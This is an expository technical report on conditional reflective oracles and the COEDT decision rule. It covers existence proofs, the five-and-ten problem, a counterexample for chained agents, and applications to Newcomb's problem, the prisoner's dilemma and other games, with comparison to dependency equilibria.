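Taking limits does not always determine a single answer. O(S, R, L, C) tests whether S returns 1 with probability above 1/4 in the cases where R returns 1. S might return 1 in 10% of those cases along one sequence of fully mixed CODs and in 90% along another, so the answer would be 0 for the first sequence and 1 for the second. Both sequences can approach the same COD, because the probability that R returns 1 approaches 0. Taylor's definition allows either answer, since each is the limit of correct ones.

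The oracle's answer also remains arbitrary when a question conditions on an impossible event. If a program returns 0 whatever the oracle answers, then even a fully mixed COD gives it no chance of returning 1, so a question that conditions on its returning 1 can receive any answer. This is not a problem for COEDT with two actions, because the agent's action is the oracle's answer, and for each answer there is an oracle that gives it.

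### Why Taylor adds the convex hull

The last step in the definition is to take weighted averages. A set of CODs is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members, and the *convex hull* of a set is the set of all such averages. Taylor writes StepHull(Q) for the convex hull of StepClosure(Q), and says that Q *leads to* Q′ if Q′ is in StepHull(Q). A COD is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

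She takes the hull because the theorem behind her existence proof requires convex sets. She thought that StepClosure(Q) might always be convex anyway, but had not proved it. The example with R and S shows that it is not always convex. Let *s* be the probability that S returns 1 given that R does, under a fully mixed COD. Compare the correct answers to two queries, one that asks whether *s* is above 1/4 and one that asks whether it is above 3/4:

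| Value of *s* | O(S, R, L, C): above 1/4? | O(S, R, H, C): above 3/4? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 1/4 | Either | 0 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 3/4 | 1 | Either |
| Above 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

If R has probability zero under Q, StepClosure(Q) contains a COD that always answers 0 to both queries and another that always answers 1 to both. Their even average answers 0 to the query about 1/4 half the time, and 1 to the query about 3/4 half the time. No value of *s* permits both, because the first requires *s* to be at most 1/4 and the second at least 3/4. So no sequence of correct answers approaches this average, and it is in StepHull(Q) but not in StepClosure(Q).

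Taking the hull therefore changes which CODs count as reflective. In this example, a reflective COD can be an even mixture of oracles that answer as if *s* were low and oracles that answer as if it were high. Each of these oracles is consistent by itself, but no single sequence of nearby distributions justifies the whole mixture.

### Why a reflective COD exists

The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem in its ordinary, finite-dimensional form. With three programs, a COD is a list of 2^81 non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all these lists is convex, bounded and includes its own boundary, as the theorem requires. Suppose that a rule assigns to each COD a set of CODs. The theorem says that some COD belongs to its own assigned set if the rule meets three conditions:

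- Every assigned set contains at least one COD.
- Every assigned set is convex.
- The rule has a *closed graph*. This means that if Q_k approaches Q, Q′_k approaches Q′, and each Q′_k belongs to the set for Q_k, then Q′ belongs to the set for Q.

*Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, a follow-up to Taylor's post on correlated oracles, compares a rule of this kind to a continuous function. It proves that the reflective distributions of correlated oracles vary in this way as a game's parameters change.

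Convexity matters for the liar program Z, as it did in the 2015 version, because the only consistent oracle gives each of the two answers with probability 1/2. A rule that allowed only 0 with certainty or 1 with certainty there would have no fixed point.

Taylor first examines the weak relation. Let Step(Q) be the set of CODs that Q weakly leads to. The rules fix the answers to some queries and leave the others free. They never conflict, because each rule concerns the answer to a single query, so at least one oracle satisfies them all. Step(Q) is convex because if two CODs both give an answer with certainty, so does any average of them. The graph of Step is closed because the probabilities in the products change continuously with Q. Suppose Q_k converges to Q, and Q′_k, chosen from Step(Q_k), also converges. If the left product is greater under Q, it is also greater under every Q_k close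 enough to Q, so the corresponding Q′_k all answer 1 with certainty, and so does their limit.

Kakutani's theorem already shows that some COD weakly leads to itself. But it doesn't determine which one, and in the five-and-ten problem one of these fixed points has the agent taking the $5. The stricter relation removes such fixed points, so Taylor has to show that at least one fixed point remains.

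StepClosure has a closed graph by construction. To show that StepClosure(Q) is never empty, Taylor mixes Q with a small amount of some fully mixed COD. The result is fully mixed, so it weakly leads to at least one COD. She reduces the amount towards zero and picks one such COD at each stage. These CODs lie in a bounded set, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem some subsequence converges, and its limit belongs to StepClosure(Q).

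Convexity is the condition that StepClosure fails. StepHull satisfies it by definition, and it is not empty because it contains StepClosure. Averaging could break the closed graph, so that property needs a proof. Suppose that Q_k approaches Q, that Q′_k approaches Q′, and that each Q′_k is an average of CODs in StepClosure(Q_k). By Carathéodory's theorem, in a space of *d* dimensions, any average of points from a set is also an average of at most *d* + 1 of them. Taylor can therefore write every Q′_k with the same fixed number of members and weights, even if the original averages use more members as *k* grows. She then picks a subsequence along which all the members and weights converge. The limiting members belong to StepClosure(Q) because its graph is closed, and their average with the limiting weights is Q′, so Q′ belongs to StepHull(Q).

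StepHull thus meets all three conditions, and some COD belongs to its own StepHull. This COD leads to itself, so it is reflective.

A reflective COD also obeys the weak rules about itself. Limits of pairs in Step stay in Step because its graph is closed, and averages stay in Step because its sets are convex. So whenever Q leads to Q′, Q also weakly leads to Q′. The stricter relation adds requirements only where the weak rules had none, so it changes nothing for questions with a well-defined answer. For a fully mixed Q, the two relations are identical.

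The nearby CODs in the definition do not have to be reflective. In the example with R, none of them can be, because a fully mixed COD gives some probability to oracles that answer R's question incorrectly. Taylor describes them as worlds in which the oracle distribution is very slightly off, so that the agent takes a suboptimal action with a very small probability.

### What the proof does not establish

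The theorem guarantees at least one reflective COD, but it doesn't determine which one an agent will face, and different ones can lead to different behaviour. Taylor asked whether the reflective CODs for a given M always form a convex set, as the reflective distributions of her earlier correlated oracles do. They do not. Her own example of a program with several consistent answers, from the post on correlated oracles, carries over:

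Y = O(Y, C, G, C)

Y returns 1 if the oracle answers that Y returns 1 more than half the time. If *x* is the probability of that answer, Y also returns 1 with probability *x*. The weak rules send any *x* above 1/2 to 1 and any *x* below 1/2 to 0. Reflective CODs exist with *x* = 1 and with *x* = 0, because the existence proof still works when restricted to CODs with either value. A weighted average of one of each, with three times as much weight on the COD with *x* = 0, has *x* = 1/4. The correct answer about this average is 0 with certainty, so it doesn't weakly lead to itself and is not reflective.

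The existence of reflective CODs for infinite sets of programs is a larger gap, which Taylor listed as an open question in 2018. The 2015 theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues isn't limited to finite sets, and Wyeth and colleagues restate its proof for all queries at once. A conditional oracle, by contrast, is defined relative to a particular finite set M, so someone has to list the relevant programs in advance, and an agent can't ask about any others. This rules out uses such as Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every program that might be producing the data.

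Taylor's argument does not extend to infinite sets as it stands. If M is infinite, there are infinitely many queries and uncountably many possible oracles. No distribution can give every oracle a positive probability, because at most n oracles can have probability 1/n or more for each n, so only countably many can have positive probability. Fully mixed CODs therefore do not exist, and under the present definition no COD would lead to any other. Carathéodory's theorem also does not apply, because it requires a finite number of dimensions.

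One might instead require a positive probability for every finite pattern of answers, and use the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, as the 2015 proof does. This may be enough for programs that always stop, but Taylor does not attempt it. Programs that may run forever would need a further definition, because the 2015 oracle assigns a probability to each such program separately, while a conditional oracle would also have to assign a probability that two such programs both return 1.

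## The decision rule built on it: two actions and three

A COEDT (conditional-oracle EDT) agent asks the conditional oracle under which of two actions success is more likely, then takes the action the answer indicates. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor proves that an agent following this rule always takes the $10. For three actions, she builds the agent from two smaller ones, but she later found that such an agent can choose a worse action than necessary.

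### A world program inside its own agent's question

COEDT is a function that takes a world program W and returns an action, 1 or 0. Write A for the program that runs the agent and returns its action, and 1 − A for the program that returns the opposite. The rule is

COEDT(W) = O(W, A, W, 1 − A)

In the five-and-ten problem, action 1 is taking the $10 and action 0 is taking the $5, so A and 1 − A are the programs T and F from the previous section.

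The agent's query contains W, which contains the agent. This does not restart the endless regress, because the agent never runs W. It copies its own source code into the right place in W's text and submits the finished text to the oracle. When W runs, it starts the agent, the agent makes one query and receives a 0 or a 1, and W outputs the corresponding reward. Nothing calls W a second time, so every program in the problem stops, as the definition of a conditional oracle requires.

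Because W returns 1 with probability equal to the agent's utility, the probability that it returns 1 given an action is the expected utility EDT assigns to that action. The agent learns only which of the two actions has the higher expected utility, not the values themselves. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and the agent loses no expected utility by following it.

COEDT needs only W, not the separate W(a) that someone had to write for the 2015 causal agent. It conditions on the output of its own code, so nobody has to decide where to intervene in the world.

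### Why the agent takes the $10

Taylor simplifies the payoffs by counting the $10 as 1 and the $5 as 0, so that W returns whatever the agent returns. Let *x* be the probability that an oracle drawn from some COD tells the agent to take the $10. The oracle's answer depends on two products:

- P(W and T) × P(F) = x × (1 − x)
- P(W and F) × P(T) = 0 × x = 0

The second product is always zero, because W never returns 1 when the agent takes the $5. The table compares what the weak rules allow with what Taylor's stricter relation allows.

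| Probability *x* of taking the $10 | First product | Second product | Answers the weak rules allow | Answers the stricter relation allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either | Take the $10 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0 | Take the $10 | Take the $10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Take the $10 | Take the $10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Either | Take the $10 |

Under the weak rules, the oracle is as free at *x* = 1 as at *x* = 0, so the agent has no better reason to take the $10 than to take the $5.

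The stricter relation involves only fully mixed CODs and their limits. In a fully mixed COD, *x* lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some oracles give each answer and every oracle has positive probability. The chance of success is then exactly 1 given the $10 and exactly 0 given the $5, whether *x* is a half or a billionth. Any COD that supplies correct answers must therefore lead the agent to take the $10 with probability 1.

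If CODs all give the same answer with probability 1, their limits and weighted averages do too. So whichever COD the questions are about, it leads only to CODs under which the agent takes the $10 with certainty. A reflective COD leads to itself, so the agent also takes the $10 with certainty under any reflective COD.

The agent also correctly evaluates taking the $5, even though it never does so. The query O(F, F, W, F) tests whether F is more likely than W to return 1, given that the agent takes the $5. In that case F always returns 1 and W never does, so the answer is 1 in every fully mixed COD. The answer is also 1 in the reflective COD, even though the probability of taking the $5 is zero. In this problem, COEDT therefore meets both requirements from the beginning of the report, because the prediction stays true when the agent acts on it and the untaken action has a sensible value.

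The proof extends to any choice between two actions where the payoff depends only on the action and on coin flips unrelated to the oracle. If the actions have utilities *u* and *v*, those are the conditional success rates in every fully mixed COD, and the agent takes the better action. The success rates match the utilities because the agent acts differently only when the oracle answers differently. An agent that takes the unusual action still runs the same code on the same hardware, unlike in the cosmic-ray example of Soares and Fallenstein, where such an agent is damaged.

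### How this differs from earlier solutions

Taylor knew of three earlier solutions to the five-and-ten problem, each with its own account of what it means for the agent to take an action it would not otherwise take. In CDT, some outside force makes the agent take the other action. Modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory for agents that search for proofs, uses mathematical models in which false statements are true, including some in which the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. The third solution is exploration, in which the agent gives every action a small positive probability and so sometimes takes one it thinks is worse. Reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, uses exploration, as do decision theories based on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

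COEDT is closest to exploration, but its agent never takes the $5, while an agent that explores 1% of the time takes it once in every hundred choices on average. COEDT's small probabilities exist only in the nearby CODs that justify the oracle's answers. Taylor described the rule as looking for an equilibrium between beliefs and behaviour that is "not-extremely-unstable", whereas EDT with an ordinary reflective oracle accepts any equilibrium. She considered this major progress in decision theory.

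### Three actions as a chain of two

The oracle gives only two answers, so a choice among three actions needs more than one query. Taylor splits the agent in two. Agent A either takes one of the actions or passes control to Agent B, which chooses between the other two. A longer list of actions needs a longer chain of agents, with one fewer agent than there are actions. All the agents run the same code, so each also receives an identifying number. Without those numbers, they would submit the same query and get the same answer.

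A's query compares the chance of success if A acts with the chance if A passes. B's query compares the chances of success given each of B's two choices. B's choice is defined even when A doesn't pass, because B's program returns an answer whether or not anyone uses it. B's query therefore also counts cases in which A has already acted and B's choice has no effect.

Arrangements like this have a weakness familiar from game theory. Suppose A expects B to choose badly. A then never passes, so B's choice makes no difference, and B has no reason to choose well. Neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Taylor argued that COEDT avoids it because, in a fully mixed COD, A sometimes passes, so B's choice sometimes affects the outcome.

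Her test case adds a $15 bill to the table. The $5 counts as 0, the $10 as 1/2 and the $15 as 1. In her proof, A's own action is worth 1/2, so A chooses between taking the $10 and passing, and B chooses between the $5 and the $15. The Nash equilibrium to avoid is the one in which A takes the $10 because B would take the $5.

The argument holds for B. Given that B chooses the $15, the payoff is 1/2 if A took the $10 and 1 if A passed. Both cases have positive probability in a fully mixed COD, so the average is above 1/2. Given that B chooses the $5, the payoff is 1/2 or 0, so the average is below 1/2. The oracle must therefore tell B to choose the $15, however A's and B's choices are correlated.

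Taylor then concludes that A must pass, because passing succeeds with probability 1, while taking the $10 succeeds with probability 1/2. Her theorem states that under any reflective COD for this problem, the agent ends up with the $15. But in a note she later added to *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, she says that bad expectations about the next agent in the chain are sometimes a problem after all.

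The difficulty is the claim that passing succeeds with probability 1. B is certain to choose the $15 under the CODs that supply the answers, but A's query is about the fully mixed CODs near the reflective one, where B sometimes chooses the $5. The definition makes B's errors rare overall, but it does not make them rare when A passes.

### A threat that nobody carries out

Taylor found the flaw using a slightly different problem. A chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing, and B chooses between a payoff of 1/2 and a payoff of 1. A should pass and B should choose 1, but there is a reflective COD under which A passes and B always chooses 1/2.

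To illustrate her argument with numbers, let ε be a small positive probability and consider this distribution of choices:

| A's choice | B's choice | Payoff | Probability | Probability if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 − ε − 2ε² | 0.9898 |
| Take 0 | 1 | 0 | ε | 0.01 |
| Pass | 1 | 1 | ε² | 0.0001 |
| Take 0 | 1/2 | 0 | ε² | 0.0001 |

Every combination has positive probability, so a fully mixed COD can produce this distribution. B chooses 1 with total probability 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101. In nearly all of those cases A takes 0 and the payoff is lost. The chance of success given that B chooses 1 is therefore

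0.0001 / 0.0101 ≈ 0.0099

B chooses 1/2 with total probability 0.9899, and A almost always passes when it does. The chance of success is then

(0.9898 × 0.5) / 0.9899 ≈ 0.49995

The correct answer to B's query is to choose 1/2. The correct answer to A's query is to pass, since passing succeeds about half the time and taking 0 never does.

Shrinking ε does not help B. Its chance of success from choosing 1 is ε / (1 + ε), which falls towards zero with ε, while its chance from choosing 1/2 stays close to a half. The correct answers stay the same as ε shrinks, and the distribution approaches one in which A always passes and B always chooses 1/2, which is exactly what those answers lead the agents to do. Neither agent uses the oracle's answers to the other queries, so those answers can't change the result. The limiting COD is reflective, and the agent gets half of what it could have.

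In that COD, A is certain to pass, so B could collect the full payoff by choosing 1. B doesn't, because in the nearby CODs B's choosing 1 usually happens to coincide with A's taking 0. Taylor calls this an irrational threat, because it would hurt A as much as B, and it affects B's choice even though A carries it out with probability 0. The low value B assigns to choosing 1 is well defined, unlike 0/0, but it is still a spurious counterfactual.

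The example depends on the coincidence. If A and B instead each made mistakes 1% of the time, independently of each other, choosing 1 would succeed whenever A passes, which is 99% of the time, and choosing 1/2 would succeed 49.5% of the time, so B would choose 1. Mistakes in a trembling-hand equilibrium are independent in this way. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise separately, so a mistake by B gives no evidence about A.

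By contrast, Taylor's definition accepts any sequence of fully mixed CODs, including those where the mistakes are correlated. The evidential equilibria in the *MIRIx Stanford report* had the same weakness.

The same probabilities show that, with these payoffs, the theorem about the three bills fails along with its proof. A takes the $10 while B chooses the $15 with probability 0.9898, A passes while B chooses the $5 with probability 0.01, and each of the other two combinations has probability 0.0001. Passing then succeeds only 0.0001 / 0.0101 of the time, or about 0.99%, against 50% for taking the $10, so A takes the $10. B still correctly chooses the $15, but A never gives it control. As ε shrinks, this too approaches a reflective COD, and the agent leaves with $10.

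Other reflective CODs give the best payoff in both problems, and independent mistakes lead to them, but the definition also admits the worse ones. Taylor had listed as an open question what kind of optimality COEDT can guarantee with only one decision-maker. For an agent built as a chain, COEDT cannot guarantee that the agent takes the best of three actions, even when the payoffs are fixed and known.

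### More answers per question

Taylor proposed to repair the three-action case with queries that have more than two possible answers. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* already provided a model for them. A query there is a list of functions that each assign a number to every possible oracle. The oracle must return the position of a function with the highest average, and it may return any of them if several tie. The averages are all conditional on the oracle's answer, which in a game is the player's action, so the query compares every alternative under that one condition. COEDT would instead need a new kind of query that values each action conditional on the agent's taking it. A reader suggested an oracle that takes two programs, *m* and *n*, which both accept an action *a*, and returns the action that maximizes P(m(a) | n(a)).

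With such an oracle, a single agent could ask which of its three actions makes success most likely. A fully mixed distribution gives each action positive probability, so if the payoffs are 0, 1/2 and 1, the conditional success rates are also 0, 1/2 and 1. The agent then takes the action worth 1 for the same reason that it takes the $10 in the original problem. There is no second agent whose mistakes could be correlated with its own.

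An oracle with two answers can achieve this too, if the queries condition on the final action instead of on the choices of A and B. The agent can compare two bills, then compare the winner with the third, much as the causal agent of 2015 did. For the $10 and the $15, it would ask whether success is more likely given that it ends up with the $10 or with the $15. Each bill has a fixed payoff, so in any fully mixed COD every comparison is correct. Taylor's chain goes wrong because B's query gives weight to cases where A has already acted, and A's query depends on mistakes that B makes after A passes.

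Neither method removes the problem when there really are two decisions. Taylor warned that it remains serious for sequential decision problems, in which one choice follows another, and for common-payoff games, in which several players want the same outcome. Suppose B moves after A and knows that A has passed, so B's query conditions on A's passing as well as on its own choice. This fixes Taylor's counterexample, because B then compares a success rate of 1 with one of 1/2, but it doesn't fix the problem with three bills. B would certainly take the $15 if A passed, but A's query still depends on nearby CODs in which B usually takes the $5 when A passes, so A takes the $10.

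In a common-payoff game, A and B are separate players, and each conditions only on its own action. If they move at the same time, B must act without knowing whether A has passed, and Taylor's counterexample applies unchanged. A similar effect appears in the folk theorems about repeated games, where threats of punishment can hold players to an outcome that is bad for all of them.

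## Predictors and opponents that share the oracle, 2018–2019

When the world contains a predictor or an opponent, the value of an action the agent never takes depends on what this other program does in nearby CODs, where the agent sometimes takes that action. Taylor's definition mostly leaves the other program's behavior there open, unless that program submits exactly the same query as the agent. A COEDT agent can therefore make either choice in Newcomb's problem, and two COEDT agents can either cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

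### Newcomb's problem with a copy of the agent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box ("one-boxing") or take both the closed box and an open box containing £1,000 ("two-boxing"). The closed box contains £1,000,000 only if a predictor foresaw that the agent would one-box.

EDT recommends one-boxing. According to Mohajeri (2023), advocates of CDT consider this wrong and a reason to reject EDT, but in 2007 Egan published a method for turning Newcomb problems into counterexamples to CDT.

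The definitions in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* are enough to work out what COEDT does in Newcomb's problem, which the paper does not discuss. Let program A return 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. The world program W runs the agent and the predictor, and returns 1 with probability equal to the agent's winnings divided by £1,001,000, the most it could win. As before, the agent's action is the answer to O(W, A, W, 1 − A).

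Suppose the predictor makes its prediction by running A. All programs share one oracle, so the predictor's copy submits the same query as the agent and gets the same answer. The prediction is therefore correct under every conditional oracle, including those that give the wrong answer. If *x* is the probability of one-boxing, the two products to compare are:

- For one-boxing: P(W and A) × P(1 − A) = (1000/1001) × x × (1 − x)
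- For two-boxing: P(W and 1 − A) × P(A) = (1/1001) × x × (1 − x)

In a fully mixed COD, *x* is strictly between 0 and 1, so the product for one-boxing is a thousand times larger. The oracle must therefore tell the agent to one-box. By the same reasoning as with the $10 bill, the agent one-boxes with certainty under every reflective COD.

The agent still one-boxes if the predictor runs A and then reverses the result at random 5% of the time. Schwarz's figures for a 95% reliable predictor then hold in every fully mixed COD.

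### A predictor that asks about the agent

A predictor could instead ask the oracle what the agent is likely to do, without running the agent's code. Let C be a program that always returns 1. The predictor submits O(A, C, 1 − A, C) to ask whether the agent is more likely to one-box than to two-box, and fills the closed box if the answer is 1.

An oracle can give any pair of answers to the agent's and the predictor's queries, so a fully mixed COD can give the four combinations any positive probabilities that add up to 1. The table shows two possibilities. In the "matched" column, the agent almost always one-boxes, and when it doesn't, the prediction usually changes too. In the "independent" column, the agent almost always two-boxes, and the agent and the prediction deviate independently, each 1% of the time.

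| Agent | Prediction | Payoff | Matched | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxing | £1,000,000 | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
| One-boxes | Two-boxing | £0 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Two-boxes | One-boxing | £1,001,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxing | £1,000 | 0.01 | 0.9801 |

With the matched deviations, one-boxing is worth about £999,900 and two-boxing about £10,900, so the correct answer to the agent's query is to one-box. Because the agent one-boxes nearly 99% of the time, the correct answer to the predictor's query is that one-boxing is more likely. These answers stay the same as the deviations shrink towards zero, so there is a reflective COD under which the agent always one-boxes and receives £1,000,000.

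With the independent deviations, the closed box is full 1% of the time whatever the agent does. One-boxing is worth £10,000 on average and two-boxing £11,000, so the correct answer to the agent's query is to two-box, and the predictor should predict that. Shrinking these deviations leads to another reflective COD, under which the agent always two-boxes and receives £1,000.

The predictor is right with probability 1 under both CODs, but the CODs differ in what the predictor does when the agent deviates, which has probability zero. One-boxing remains optimal if the closed box is empty in more than one in a thousand of the rare two-boxing cases, while two-boxing remains optimal only if the box is full in fewer than one in a thousand of the rare one-boxing cases. A wider range of deviations therefore supports one-boxing, but under Taylor's definition a COD qualifies if even one suitable sequence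 leads to it.

Under other reflective CODs, the agent one-boxes exactly half the time. The predictor's query is then a tie, so the prediction can be random. The agent's query is also a tie if the box is full 50.05% of the time when the agent one-boxes and 49.95% when it two-boxes, because that difference is worth exactly £1,000.

If the definition required mistakes to be independent, it would prevent the bad result in Taylor's counterexample with three actions. But in Newcomb's problem with this predictor, the requirement would keep the agent from one-boxing with certainty and cost it almost a million pounds.

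Running the agent's code guarantees one-boxing only if the predictor's query and the agent's are written identically. Let N be a program that always returns the same result as 1 − A but is written differently. If the predictor submits O(W, A, W, N), its query has the same meaning as the agent's, and the correct answers are always the same except in a tie. But the two queries have separate entries in the oracle's table, and a fully mixed COD gives some probability to oracles that answer them differently. This makes the independent deviations possible again, along with two-boxing.

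### When every player uses COEDT

In 2018, Taylor listed as an open question what the equilibrium concept would be for games with more than one COEDT agent. COEDT players share a single draw of the oracle, so their moves can be correlated. The concept therefore can't simply be Nash equilibrium, which Fallenstein and colleagues obtained from causal agents and independent oracle calls.

Each player with two moves applies the COEDT rule to a program that computes that player's payoff. These programs differ between players, so their queries differ too, as in Newcomb's problem with the predictor that asks about the agent.

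A *fully mixed conditional equilibrium* is a probability distribution over the outcomes of a game that satisfies two conditions:

1. Every combination of moves has positive probability.
2. For each player, the expected payoff given a move is the same for all of that player's moves.

In other words, learning its own move would not change what a player expects to receive. Two theorems connect these distributions to reflective CODs:

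- Every fully mixed conditional equilibrium is the result of some reflective COD.
- If a COD gives every outcome positive probability but the outcomes don't form a fully mixed conditional equilibrium, the COD is not reflective.

When each player has two moves, both theorems follow from the weak rules. If a player is indifferent between its moves, the products in its query are equal and the oracle may give either answer with any probability, including the probabilities that produce the equilibrium. If a player is not indifferent, the oracle must give the better answer with certainty, so the player would never make its other move and some outcomes would have probability zero.

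"Fully mixed" here describes the outcomes, not the oracles. A reflective COD can't give every oracle positive probability, because some queries have only one correct answer. For example, given that A returns 1, the oracle must always say that A is more likely than 1 − A to return 1. The reflective COD in the first theorem randomises the players' moves but answers such queries correctly. It is a limit of fully mixed CODs that produce the same outcomes.

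The second theorem can fail when a player has three moves and consists of a chain of two agents. Suppose A either makes the first move or passes to B, which chooses between the second move, which always pays 0.6, and the third, which always pays 0.4. The first move pays 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 if it plays right. The opponent doesn't care about the outcome.

Suppose A and B each choose either option half the time, independently. Suppose also that when A acts, the opponent plays left 40% of the time if B's unused choice is the second move, and 60% of the time if it is the third. Acting and passing are then both worth 0.5 to A, and B's two choices are also worth 0.5 each. The COD can be reflective even though the second move yields more than the third, because, as described earlier, B's query counts cases in which A has already acted.

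### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, let each player receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

COEDT players can also cooperate. Suppose both cooperate 65% of the time, both defect 15% of the time, and each player defects alone 10% of the time. A player's expected payoff is (0.65 × 3 + 0.10 × 0) / 0.75 = 2.6 given that it cooperates, and (0.10 × 5 + 0.15 × 1) / 0.25 = 2.6 given that it defects. This distribution is a fully mixed conditional equilibrium, so some reflective COD produces it.

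It belongs to a continuous family. If *x* is the probability that a given player cooperates, each player defects alone with probability 2x(1 − x)/(3 + x), and the expected payoff is (3 + 9x)/(3 + x), which rises from 1 to 3 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. The theorems do not apply at the ends of the family, certain defection and certain cooperation, because some outcomes there have probability zero, but both ends can be checked directly by choosing rare deviations.

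**Mutual cooperation.** Suppose both players defect together with probability ε, and each defects alone with probability ε². If ε is 0.01, a player that defects expects (0.01 × 1 + 0.0001 × 5) / 0.0101, or about 1.04, while one that cooperates expects almost 3. The oracle's answer to both is to cooperate, and it stays the same as ε shrinks. More generally, if the other player matches a rare defection with probability *m*, the defector expects *m* + 5(1 − *m*). This is below 3 when *m* is above one half, so certain cooperation is then reflective.

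**Mutual defection.** If each player independently cooperates with probability ε, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3ε and defecting 1 + 4ε, so the oracle's answers lead both to defect. If the other player instead matches a rare act of cooperation with probability *m*, cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting about 1, so both still defect as long as *m* is below one third.

Suppose player 1 almost always cooperates while player 2 almost always defects. Player 1's payoff from cooperating is then close to 0. If it defects, it receives either 1 or 5, so defecting is worth at least 1 however the deviations are chosen. The oracle must tell player 1 to defect, so certain one-sided defection is not reflective.

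COEDT therefore allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. If the players made exactly the same queries, they would always make the same move, so they would cooperate under every reflective COD, like the agent whose predictor runs the agent's code.

### Chicken and the stag hunt

Two drivers in a game of Chicken head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver always gets 4 for swerving, and gets 5 for going straight if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. A driver is indifferent between the two actions if, when they go straight, the other driver swerves with probability 80%, since 0.8 × 5 = 4. The fully mixed conditional equilibria form a line. If *t* is the probability of a crash, each driver goes straight alone with probability 4*t*, and both swerve with probability 1 − 9*t*, where *t* is between 0 and 1/9. Each driver's expected payoff is 4 everywhere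 on this line, and the mixed Nash equilibrium is the point at *t* = 0.04.

If both drivers had to use the same probability of going straight and randomised independently, the best probability would be 10%. Each would then expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. This strategy is not a COEDT equilibrium, because a driver expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 given that it goes straight and only 4 given that it swerves. The oracle's answers would therefore lead it to go straight every time.

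The drivers would do better still, averaging 4.5 each, if a fair coin decided which of them went straight. This is a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told to swerve knows that the other is going straight and that disobeying would cause a crash. But a COEDT agent compares a payoff of 5 given that it goes straight with 4 given that it swerves, and so rejects the coin. It knows the distribution over oracles but not which oracle was drawn, so it treats its own move as evidence about the other driver's. A driver in a correlated equilibrium instead takes its instruction as given and considers disobeying it.

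The two outcomes in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight are reflective on their own. When deviations are independent, the driver that swerves expects almost nothing from going straight, and the other already gets the highest possible payoff. Neither outcome is connected to the line of equilibria worth 4.

In the *stag hunt*, hunting a hare always pays 1, while hunting a stag pays 2 if both players do it and 0 to a player who does it alone. Again there is a line of equilibria, all worth 1 to each player, in which a player who hunts the stag is joined by the other exactly half the time. In a separate equilibrium, both players always hunt the stag and get 2 each. Neither can gain by deviating, because switching to a hare pays 1 whatever the other player does.

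But hunting hare with certainty is also reflective, provided that the other player joins fewer than half of the rare stag hunts. Both players would prefer to hunt the stag together, but COEDT does not ensure that they do.

### Dependency equilibria

Philosophers had already developed a very similar idea without oracles. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus build on a 2003 proposal by Spohn. They keep the usual assumption that players' choices do not cause each other, but drop the assumption that they are probabilistically independent. A *dependency equilibrium* is a distribution over outcomes in which each player maximises its expected utility conditional on its own choice. When every outcome has positive probability, this is the same requirement as in a fully mixed conditional equilibrium.

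The choices of COEDT players have a common cause, because the players use the same random draw of the oracle. Spohn and colleagues reply to the objection that such players engage in magical thinking, as if choosing to cooperate could make the other player cooperate, by pointing out that a correlation can come from a common cause. Two criminals with a long career of joint crimes, for example, may have come to think alike before the police put them in separate cells, so their choices can be correlated even though neither influences the other.

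Spohn and colleagues also use limits to define the value of an untaken move. An essentially equivalent version uses a ranked list of distributions. If the condition has probability zero under the top distribution, the player consults the next one. To support mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players could cooperate under the top distribution and defect under the next. Each player then expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

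Their simplified version of the ultimatum game shows that a threat nobody carries out can also lead to a good result. A proposer divides $4 either 3 to 1 in its own favour or 2 to 2, and a respondent accepts or rejects. If the respondent rejects, both receive nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, the proposer keeps $3 and the respondent accepts. The fair split is also a dependency equilibrium if rejection is likely enough given the unfair proposal. The same kind of correlation made B settle for half the available payoff in Taylor's counterexample, but here it leads to an equal division.

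The limit definitions of dependency equilibrium and COEDT differ when payoffs are tied. Spohn and colleagues require a player's move to be best only in the limit, so it may be slightly worse than the alternative at every step of the sequence. They remark that one might want to exclude this. Taylor's definition excludes it because the oracle's answers must be correct for each fully mixed COD in the sequence.

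The game of Hi-Lo shows the difference. Two players receive 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. In one dependency equilibrium, player 1 always chooses High and player 2 always chooses Low. Both receive nothing, and each believes that if it switched, the other would switch too.

This outcome is not reflective under COEDT. In a nearby fully mixed COD, let α be the small probability that both choose High and β the small probability that both choose Low. Player 1 expects about 2α from High. Its expected payoff from Low is β divided by the tiny probability that it chooses Low, which is far more than β. High is therefore correct for player 1 only if 2α is far larger than β. By the same reasoning, Low is correct for player 2 only if β is far larger than 2α. These requirements are contradictory, so at least one player must switch.

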